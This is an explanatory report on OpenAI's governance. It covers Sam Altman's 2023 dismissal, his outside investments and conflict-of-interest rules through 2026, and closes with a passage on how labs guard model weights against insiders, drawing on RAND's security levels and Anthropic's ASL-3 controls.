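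That explains why OpenAI's executives might have chosen Altman, but not why he would have kept the arrangement from the board. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the directors he owned the fund. If she is right, they could not weigh the tax advantage against the loss of control.

In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which Altman had invested. Rain would have needed to know OpenAI's technical requirements, but as a supplier it had no obvious need for model weights or training methods. The main danger was that OpenAI would choose the wrong chips, or pay too much for them, because Altman owned part of Rain. Disinterested directors could have approved the purchase, but only if they knew about his investment.

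Shivon Zilis, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, testified that she had a similar concern about Helion, a nuclear fusion company that Altman and Brockman had both invested in. When OpenAI considered a deal with Helion, she wondered why the lab would place a major bet on a "speculative technology", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe and the chip company Cerebras, in which he has financial stakes, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In all these cases, directors would naturally worry about OpenAI's money, since a lab can waste a great deal on a power company without giving it any AI technology.

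### What the directors did not know

Altman testified that he recused himself from related-party deals and let the boards of the companies involved decide. Recusal stops an executive from approving their own deal, but it works only if the other directors know which companies the executive has a stake in. *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (Business Today, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's directors were uneasy in 2023 about how little they knew of Altman's investments. Some felt that without better disclosure they could not tell how he might benefit from the deals he pursued for OpenAI.

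Altman's outside ventures mattered more because of how OpenAI paid him. He held no direct equity in the lab, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000. This gave him less reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of its mission, but also less reason to bargain hard on its behalf. A chief executive with a large stake in a lab loses money if the lab licenses its technology too cheaply. In a deal between OpenAI and one of his own companies, Altman would have had a financial interest only in his company's side, although he still had his job and reputation to lose.

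Short of dismissing Altman, the directors could have demanded a full list of his holdings, required him to bring them every contract between OpenAI and his ventures, and forbidden him to discuss unpublished research with those companies. But they would have had to rely on him to complete the list honestly and keep quiet about the research. According to Hagey and colleagues, the directors had come to feel that they needed to double-check almost everything he told them. In a deposition played at the trial, McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

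Dismissing Altman had a serious drawback as a way to protect OpenAI's technology, because he was much freer to compete once he no longer owed the company a chief executive's duty of loyalty. Over the weekend he discussed starting a company that would hire former OpenAI employees, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. Several venture capital firms, including some that had already invested in OpenAI, were ready to back whatever he did next.

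### The five days

On Thursday evening, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news at noon on Friday. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company later that day.

OpenAI's executives then spent about 40 minutes on a call asking the directors for examples of Altman's lack of candour. The directors refused, citing legal reasons. When they returned a few hours later, they said Altman had been so deft that they could not give a specific example, according to people familiar with the executives' side of the conversation. This answer hurt the directors' position because, although they had the legal power to choose a chief executive, they needed the staff to keep working for the new one.

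On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and would file the papers when Washington state's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". GeekWire found the exchange among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

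OpenAI's executives told the directors that the board might destroy the company. Toner replied that destroying it "would actually be consistent with the mission". On Sunday night the directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and members of his team.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Microsoft prepared a floor for the employees in an office of its subsidiary LinkedIn, with laptops and clusters of AI chips.

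On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a new board. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Microsoft still had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its executives were helping to choose the directors. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", but Altman accepted him. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, also became a director, and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive that night.

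Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Star, reports that the departing directors had pushed to keep D'Angelo, partly so that someone would remember what had happened. They also refused Altman's request for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

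### What Microsoft could have taken over

Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. The money would have matched the employees' pay and unvested OpenAI equity. It came to about $32 million for each of 770 people, and was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 for its stake and licence.

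The price makes sense because Microsoft already had the licence and the cloud. It still needed the know-how to build the next generation of models, and OpenAI's employees held much of it. If most of them had moved to Microsoft, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work under a different board.

Most of the protections that OpenAI's founders had designed would not have applied at Microsoft. Neither the Charter nor the nonprofit's legal purpose bound Microsoft, and the AGI clause would presumably not have covered models that Microsoft trained alone. The directors would have kept OpenAI's copies of the weights and could have tried to enforce its confidentiality agreements. But they would have had perhaps 70 employees left and would have been suing the company that supplied OpenAI's computers. Microsoft could also have argued that its licence already entitled it to some of the disputed technology.

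Microsoft's offer undermines Toner's argument that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit might reasonably close a company that had become dangerous if doing so would stop or at least slow the dangerous work. With Microsoft's offer, the work would probably have continued, and the directors would have given up their influence over it. In Toner's defence, moving hundreds of researchers and rebuilding their systems would have taken time. She was also answering people who wanted Altman back and had reason to exaggerate the danger to the company.

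Nobody knows how many employees would have left, and signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. The dismissal had put the employees' share sale on hold, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than at Microsoft. Nadella testified that hiring them "was definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to competitors. No OpenAI employees had moved into the LinkedIn office when Hagey and colleagues published their account. Even so, the directors could not safely assume the staff were bluffing. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, had resigned on the first night, and Murati later testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

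Zilis told the court that the episode changed her view of the Microsoft partnership. She recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying because it implied complete control. Microsoft had less legal power than that, since it could not appoint or dismiss any of OpenAI's directors. But in November 2023 it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, which made it very hard for the directors to use their powers.

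### The case for Altman

The ventures could have helped OpenAI. The lab badly needed computing power. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. People familiar with Tigris told Bloomberg that its chips would lower the cost of running ChatGPT. OpenAI would have struggled to raise tens of billions of dollars for chips on top of what it needed for its own research, so an ordinary company may also have been the only realistic way to pay for them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was interested in investing in Tigris too, which suggests that it did not expect the chip company to harm the lab, although it might have profited from Tigris either way. The device could have given OpenAI a product of its own that did not depend on phone makers.

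There is also no public evidence that any of Altman's ventures improperly received OpenAI's weights, code or training methods. Tigris did not yet exist as a company that could receive them. Any worry the directors had about misuse of the lab's technology would have been about future misuse.

Altman's defenders can also cite the directors' explanation. The public announcement was about Altman's candour, and in a memo to staff on Sunday the directors wrote that the decision was "not about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances". They called it a "governance issue" and wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They did not mention intellectual property. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff in a memo on Saturday that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out malfeasance.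 His memo is weak evidence of the directors' motives because the executives were still trying to get an explanation from them.

The directors' memo is consistent with the reported concern. They listed several things the decision was not about, and outside ventures were not among them. A chief executive telling the board too little about his other companies could also be described as a governance issue. But if the directors thought Altman was likely to take the lab's technology elsewhere, they had a strong reason to tell the employees, who were threatening to leave with him. They may have kept quiet on legal advice, or because they had suspicions but no proof.

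### How much the concern mattered

Judging by the directors' later statements, the ventures played a small part in the decision. In May 2024 Toner gave her first long interview about the dismissal, to the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic.

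Toner's other examples also concern honesty and management. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*. Two executives had sent the directors screenshots and documents to support their complaints about him, and had used the phrase "psychological abuse". Toner's remark about the Startup Fund was also an objection to Altman's failure to disclose information. She did not say the fund had misused OpenAI's technology.

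OpenAI replied that a later review had found the decision was not based on concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors, customers or business partners. This finding is similar to the directors' own memo, and neither mentions Altman's ventures. When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, so its new directors evidently thought the old rules needed improving.

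Testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports Toner's account of her motives. She said under oath that the dismissal resulted from a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, rather than any single action. McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The reported Middle East fundraising for Tigris took place in the weeks before the dismissal, so his distrust cannot have started with it.

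Both news organisations that reported the concern in 2023 later published fuller accounts that focused on honesty. In December 2023 Bloomberg's sources described months of worry about Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and lack of transparency. His conversations about removing Toner had especially troubled the directors. He told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. OpenAI said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Keach Hagey, one of the three Wall Street Journal reporters who had written about the intellectual property question, later wrote a longer account for a book, which also presents the loss of trust as the main cause of the dismissal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, calls that account "by far the most well-researched and complete piece" on the dismissal.

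The directors' testimony may leave out some of what they knew about Altman's ventures, because the lawyers questioning them were arguing about a charity's mission and Altman's honesty. The judge accepted the jury's finding that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and so did not rule on whether Altman had misled the board or whether his ventures endangered OpenAI's technology.

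The ventures most likely added to the directors' existing distrust of Altman. The directors would probably have dismissed him without them, since the reasons Toner and McCauley gave under oath do not depend on Tigris or the device. If the directors had trusted him, they could probably have dealt with the ventures in the ordinary way, by asking what he owned and setting terms before OpenAI shared anything.

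## 2024 to 2026: conflict-of-interest rules for executives' other companies

After November 2023, OpenAI had a new board but the same chief executive, Sam Altman, with the same outside investments. Companies usually handle such investments with a conflict-of-interest policy, which sets out what executives must disclose and who makes the decision when the company deals with a business they have a stake in. OpenAI strengthened its policy in 2024. By May 2026, a congressional committee, ten state attorneys general and Elon Musk's lawyers were questioning how well OpenAI handled Altman's conflicts.

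### How a conflict rule works

If a lab wanted to buy electricity from a power company that its chief executive partly owned, a thorough policy would take the purchase through five steps.

1. The chief executive discloses the stake, any seat on the power company's board and what they could gain from the deal. A standing list of holdings works better than disclosure deal by deal, because directors can then spot a conflict that the executive has overlooked or kept quiet about.
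2. The chief executive steps aside, which lawyers call recusal. Under a strict policy they stay out of the whole matter, including the first suggestion and the negotiations. Under a loose one they only abstain from the final decision.
3. Directors with no stake in the power company decide. They need time to look at alternatives, such as another supplier.
4. Someone independent checks the price, by collecting rival bids or by asking for a valuation from a firm that the chief executive did not choose.
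5. The two companies put the terms in writing, so that the board can later compare what the lab paid and received with what the directors approved.

Executives have good reason to cooperate, since under Delaware law such approval helps shield the deal from challenge. Recusal is often the weak step because the employees who negotiate in the chief executive's place still report to the chief executive and know which outcome would make their boss richer.

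### OpenAI's rules after the 2024 review

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for about three months, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In March 2024 the new board reinstated Altman as a director. OpenAI announced the stronger conflict policy at the same time, along with new governance guidelines, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could matter as much as the policy, because staff may learn of an undisclosed deal long before the directors do.

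According to *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Jin and Clark, 2026), the board also said that a new audit committee would examine any conflicts of interest that Altman, the other officers or the directors might have. OpenAI has not made the policy's details public, so outsiders cannot tell whether executives must list all their holdings, whether they must recuse themselves as soon as a deal is suggested, or whether the policy covers anything besides payments and investments.

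In one public change, Altman gave up ownership and control of the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024), which cited a regulatory filing of 29 March. Control went to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. ThePrint adds that the fund was investing $175 million from OpenAI partners such as Microsoft, and none of OpenAI's own money. The transfer did not by itself give OpenAI's directors a say over which start-ups the fund backs or what early access to models those start-ups receive.

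Altman has many investments for the audit committee to review. He built up stakes in hundreds of start-ups while running the investment firm Y Combinator. GeekWire reported that financial disclosures in Musk's lawsuit put Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. According to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese summary with a sensational tone, The Wall Street Journal identified more than 80 companies in his portfolio in June 2026, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them. One of them was the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI placed a large order with Cerebras, the company went public, and the value of Altman's stake rose more than sixfold in about half a year.

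### Buying the device company

OpenAI dealt with one of the ventures from 2023, Jony Ive's start-up io, by buying it in 2025, and the two are developing AI hardware that does not rely on a screen, according to AINews' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces*.

The acquisition addresses the concern about separate governance that Bloomberg's source described in 2023, because OpenAI's board now has authority over the device, including which models run on it and what data it collects. Before the device ships, the board can also decide whether it will carry a small model's weights.

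But buying the venture creates another conflict, because its owners gain from a high price. An executive who held shares in it would be selling to their own employer, so the board would need to take the acquisition through the same five steps as any other related-party deal. A lab also cannot buy every company its chief executive invests in. Fusion power, for example, is far outside OpenAI's business.

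### Helion

Altman has owned shares in Helion, the nuclear fusion company, since 2014. He became its chairman in 2015 and contributed $375 million of a $500 million funding round in 2021. By June 2024 OpenAI was in talks to buy "vast quantities of electricity" from it, and Altman had recused himself, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*. The companies reached an agreement that year. Altman later testified that it gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power from Helion in future, and that OpenAI had never bought any.

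Helion then fell behind on its promises and began to run short of cash. Altman asked OpenAI to lead Helion's next funding round, according to Jin and Clark. Under the proposal, OpenAI would invest roughly $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter to Altman that quotes their report.

At the proposed $35 billion valuation, OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million, which would probably have given it little influence. The new share price would also have set the paper value of existing investors' shares. The proposed valuation was about six and a half times the $5.4 billion valuation from Helion's previous round in January 2025.

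Altman owned roughly a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. If the $35 billion valuation included OpenAI's investment and nobody else had put in new money, his shares would have been worth about $10.5 billion after the deal, a paper gain of nearly $9 billion, or about $18 for each dollar OpenAI spent. Any other investors in the round would have diluted his stake and made the gain somewhat smaller, and he could not easily have sold so many shares at that price. Their paper value still matters to him because, according to Jin and Clark, he has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies.

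OpenAI did not join the round, but Business Today reported that it obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion cited that contract in talks with prospective investors, so OpenAI helped support the value of Altman's stake.

In June 2026, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. SiliconANGLE's *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (2026) lists SoftBank among the other investors. At that valuation, the 1.4% stake that OpenAI had considered buying for $500 million would have been worth about $220 million. The comparison is imperfect because Thrive and SoftBank both have large stakes in OpenAI and had reason to please Altman, so their valuation was not independent. Altman had also asked SoftBank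 to join Helion's 2025 round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Even so, investors who knew both companies well paid less than half the price that OpenAI had been asked to consider.

Under cross-examination in May 2026, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By that account, he could have proposed the investment without breaking the rule. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power. He had done this while chairing Helion, which hoped to sell energy to OpenAI. He left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson said he left to let the two companies explore partnerships, and that he had recused himself from a potential deal between them.

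Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the court that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. The directors of 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments, so if Taylor is right, the disclosure step now works much better. Taylor is well placed to know what Altman told the new board, but he was defending rules his own board had adopted.

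Some OpenAI employees were "unnerved" by the proposal even though it had been disclosed to the directors. They avoided a channel that colleagues had created on the messaging service Slack to discuss the investment, because they worried that their comments might end up in court. This worry gave them a reason not to write the candid advice that a board needs when it relies on staff to analyse a deal.

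In Altman's defence, OpenAI needs enormous amounts of power, and a chief executive who knows the energy industry could reasonably bring his board an idea from it. The directors were free to say no, and OpenAI kept its money. A stricter rule, requiring someone else to find and propose any deal with Helion, would have done OpenAI little harm and spared the staff from evaluating their chief executive's suggestion.

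### Stoke Space, Reddit and Brockman

In the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker that hopes to challenge Musk's SpaceX, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. The pitch included data centres in space. Altman owns Stoke shares through Hydrazine, his family office (a firm that manages a wealthy person's investments). The public did not learn of his shareholding until Jin and Clark reported it in April 2026.

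Outsiders can't easily check why an executive suggests a deal. Data centres in space may or may not be a sensible long-term investment for a lab short of computing power, and Altman may have invested in Stoke because he believed in the idea. Disinterested directors can compare the proposal with other rocket companies, but they would start with only one candidate.

OpenAI handled its data deal with the social media company Reddit differently. Altman and entities he controls owned 7.6% of Reddit in 2024, making him its third-largest outside shareholder. He still helped negotiate the $200 million deal. He testified that it arose from mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to participate because he knew the most about the matter. Directors who know about a stake can make such an exception, and sometimes should, but they lose the benefit of recusal because the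 person bargaining for OpenAI profits if Reddit gets a better price.

When Altman steps aside, the natural candidate to replace him is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman disclosed during the trial that he holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman, a percentage of Altman's family fund, and a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion. He would probably lose more from a bad deal for OpenAI than he could gain through Altman's fund. His ties to Altman still matter, because directors who want a disinterested negotiator have to ask about that person's holdings too, including indirect ones that a simple list of companies might miss.

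### The 2026 inquiries and the trial

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent the committee's letter on 8 May 2026. He was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they own. He set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing from whichever OpenAI officer oversees the audit committee and for all documents since 2015 about that committee and the conflict policies. Those documents could resolve most of the open questions about what the 2024 policy requires. Neither OpenAI's response nor any findings are public.

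On 12 May ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists their states as Montana, which led the group, West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) also gives the total as ten, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* incorrectly gives it as six.

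The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of those shares because the funds invest in pools that would include OpenAI. According to Beecher Local's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* (2026), they also wanted OpenAI to disclose what the old board had found about Altman's candour and outside investments, what the company had done about it since, and how it would manage his conflicts in future.

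The SEC has not publicly answered. OpenAI filed its first paperwork for a share sale in June, as Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reported. In a confidential filing, the SEC's staff can question the company about related-party deals before investors see anything. The Information obtained some of the figures. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. Much of that was payment for computing power from investors such as Microsoft, so the figure says little about Altman's own companies. (Several states also subpoenaed OpenAI that month, but Condon, in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, describes an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users.)

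Musk's lawsuit was the best chance of a court ruling on Altman's dealings. His complaint accused Altman of directing OpenAI towards deals with companies in which Altman held a stake, including Helion, and asked the court to remove him, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. But the trial ended on 18 May, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors, who deliberated for two hours, were only advising the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

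The jurors ruled only on timing, so they made no finding on whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal the next day, The Decoder reported. No ruling on an appeal has become public. The case is useful here mainly for evidence that OpenAI had not volunteered, such as Brockman's stakes and Altman's definition of recusal.

### Musk, Tesla and xAI

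Musk has faced a similar accusation from shareholders of the electric car company Tesla. He founded xAI, a rival to OpenAI, in 2023 while he was Tesla's chief executive. In June 2024, a pension fund for bakers and Teamsters in Cleveland and two individual shareholders sued him and Tesla's board on the company's behalf, alleging that he had breached his duty to Tesla by launching xAI, according to TechYes.

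Altman's dealings with Helion and Musk's with xAI call for different rules. Helion sought a transaction with OpenAI, which disinterested directors could approve or refuse. Musk could start xAI without any contract with Tesla, so a policy that covers only transactions would not have applied when he founded it. The Tesla shareholders had to rely on the corporate opportunity doctrine and on their claim that Musk had moved Tesla's staff and money to his other companies. Musk had promoted Tesla for years as more than a car maker, which would help them argue that AI was part of its business.

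No court has decided whether the shareholders are right. They sued in Delaware hours before Tesla's shareholders voted on moving the company's legal home to Texas. Tesla then adopted the bylaw that led to the Delaware dismissal in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) notes that Texas lets companies restrict suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf. No decision on the plaintiffs' appeal has become public. If they lose, most of the practical power to object will belong to Tesla's directors, whom the plaintiffs accuse of doing nothing.

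Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which he also runs, and this makes a remedy for Tesla harder to design. In *Guth v. Loft*, the court could treat Guth's interest in Pepsi as Loft's property because Pepsi was a distinct business. To do the same for Tesla, a court would have to work out how much of SpaceX's value comes from xAI, and how much of xAI's value comes from Tesla's engineers.

### When the venture receives technology

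The Tesla shareholders complained about staff as well as money, while most of the scrutiny of OpenAI has concerned only money. Comer asked about inflated valuations, and the attorneys general asked about investors' losses. The same five steps could protect a lab's technology, but the directors would have to ask different questions at each step.

| Step | If the board is protecting money | If the board is protecting technology |
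|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What does the executive own? | Which models, staff and unpublished methods has the venture used? |
| Recusal | Who negotiates the price? | Who assigns researchers to the venture's project? |
| Disinterested approval | Is the deal good for the lab? | Would the directors accept what the venture could do with the technology? |
| Independent pricing | Would a stranger pay the same? | Would the lab have given a stranger the same access? |
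| Written terms | What does each side pay and receive? | Does the venture get hosted access or weights, for which uses, and what happens afterwards? |

A deal can meet the requirement in the middle column by having a fair price while the directors learn nothing about the right-hand column. OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that studies ageing, is the clearest example of technology going to one of Altman's companies. Altman has invested $180 million in Retro, according to The Decoder, and is its biggest investor. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science* (2025) reported that OpenAI said no money changed hands in the collaboration. A policy that applied only to payments would therefore not have covered it.

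OpenAI made a model for the project, GPT-4b micro, by taking a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of its main models at the time, and training it further on protein sequences, biological texts and data about proteins' shapes. Retro's scientists used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, a set of proteins that can turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells. For one of the two proteins, more than 30% of the model's suggestions outperformed the natural version in a laboratory screen, compared with a typical success rate of under 10%. The best redesigned proteins led cells to produce over 50 times as much of the chemical markers of stem cells as the natural versions did, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025).

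Retro thus received something valuable that its competitors could not buy. In a closing note, OpenAI wrote that the model was for research and "not broadly available", and that Altman was an investor in Retro. It also said that its research team had formed the collaboration, which suggests that Altman did not arrange it. That would be a stricter form of recusal than he described for Helion. OpenAI also published the findings so that other scientists could build on them.

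The other terms are not public, including whether Retro holds a copy of the weights or had only hosted access, whether it may keep using the model, who owns the new proteins, and whether OpenAI shares in any profits. A board would care most about the weights, since a model that designs proteins could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Nobody has suggested that Retro misused the model, and OpenAI's directors would probably have approved of the research. Wallstreetcn reports that Altman's stake in Retro was worth $258 million by December 2025, but there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from OpenAI's help.

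In January 2026 OpenAI invested in the first large funding round of Merge Labs, which is developing devices that connect the brain to computers. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". OpenAI also promised to collaborate with the company on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports that the round raised about $250 million and valued Merge at roughly $850 million. OpenAI did not disclose the financial terms of its own investment.

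An audit committee could check the price OpenAI paid for its Merge shares against what other investors paid, but it would have no such comparison for the models OpenAI supplies to Merge. OpenAI expects Merge's devices to use AI that can interpret a person's intent from noisy signals. Its directors might reasonably object to some lawful uses of that AI, such as advertising based on brain activity. Unless OpenAI's stake is large enough to control Merge, it could prevent such uses only through its terms for supplying the technology. OpenAI has not said whether it set any such terms.

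Staff time is even harder to price. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which Thrive Capital had set up to start and acquire companies that could benefit from AI. OpenAI planned to place teams inside those companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). Engineers who work there for months will explain how OpenAI builds and adapts its models, if only because their work requires it. The directors can limit what those engineers share, but they would need to do so before the teams move in.

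## 2024 to 2026: keeping weights, code and staff knowledge inside the lab

Conflict rules cover transfers that an executive proposes openly. Labs also have to stop employees, partners and customers from taking technology without permission. They guard weights mainly with technical controls and know-how mainly with the law. They also have to monitor how customers use their accounts to guard against distillation.

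### RAND's five security levels

In a study of how to secure model weights, RAND (2024) explained why a thief would want them more than any other part of a lab's technology. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone with a copy of the weights could have avoided that expense and run the model for less than half a cent per about 750 words.

Weights are also easier to protect than most of what a lab owns, because the file is enormous and few employees need to read all of it, even if they use the model every day. A model's architecture, the design chosen before training, is harder to protect because many more people need to know it and an engineer can remember it.

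The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
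| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders appear at level 3 because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. One defence at that level is a copy-resistant interface, which lets staff run a model or measure its performance without reading out the weights file. A RAND newsletter lists steps labs could take immediately, including authorising fewer people to access the weights and setting up programmes to detect insider threats.

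The best-known leaks suggest that partners deserve as much attention as employees. RAND counts one or possibly two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, and cites examples from Meta and the French lab Mistral. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers before it appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases the developer had chosen to hand over a copy, so better security on its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

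### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's abilities to the protections it must have. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of the policy's safety levels (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed this level but applied it as a precaution. The security half of the standard involved more than 100 controls, most of them common at other security-conscious companies.

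Two-party approval is the control that applies most directly to insiders. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request, which expires automatically. A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse, and leaves a record of the request either way. Other rules allow only approved programs to run on staff laptops and require extra review of changes to sensitive code.

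Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it called preliminary and more unusual than the others. Because the weights are a large file, a low enough limit would make copying them out take weeks, giving security staff time to notice.

Anthropic says in its detailed report on the ASL-3 standard that the standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders". Its policy defines these as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. They include the employees who could most easily copy a model. Two-party approval still applies to them, but Anthropic does not commit to its defences being enough. ASL-3 therefore covers less insider risk than RAND's level 3, despite the similar name. Anthropic said it would keep working on the problem, and that 5.2% of its employees had security-related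 jobs, near the bottom of its 5–10% target range.

In the original policy, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against states might be beyond any single company, and expected governments to help. Version 3.0, published in early 2026, added a public roadmap with graded goals. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* says these include "moonshot R&D" in information security. Anthropic will also publish regular risk reports, which outside experts will review under certain conditions. A board could learn more from these reviews than from management's assurances, provided the reviewers can see the details that Anthropic removes from the public version.

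In its safety framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels directly and recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research than for most others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5, the highest, into requirements for AI data centres. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though labs were increasingly confining the weights to data centres.

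### How long two terabytes takes to leave

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes. Each byte is 8 bits, so the file contains 16 trillion bits.

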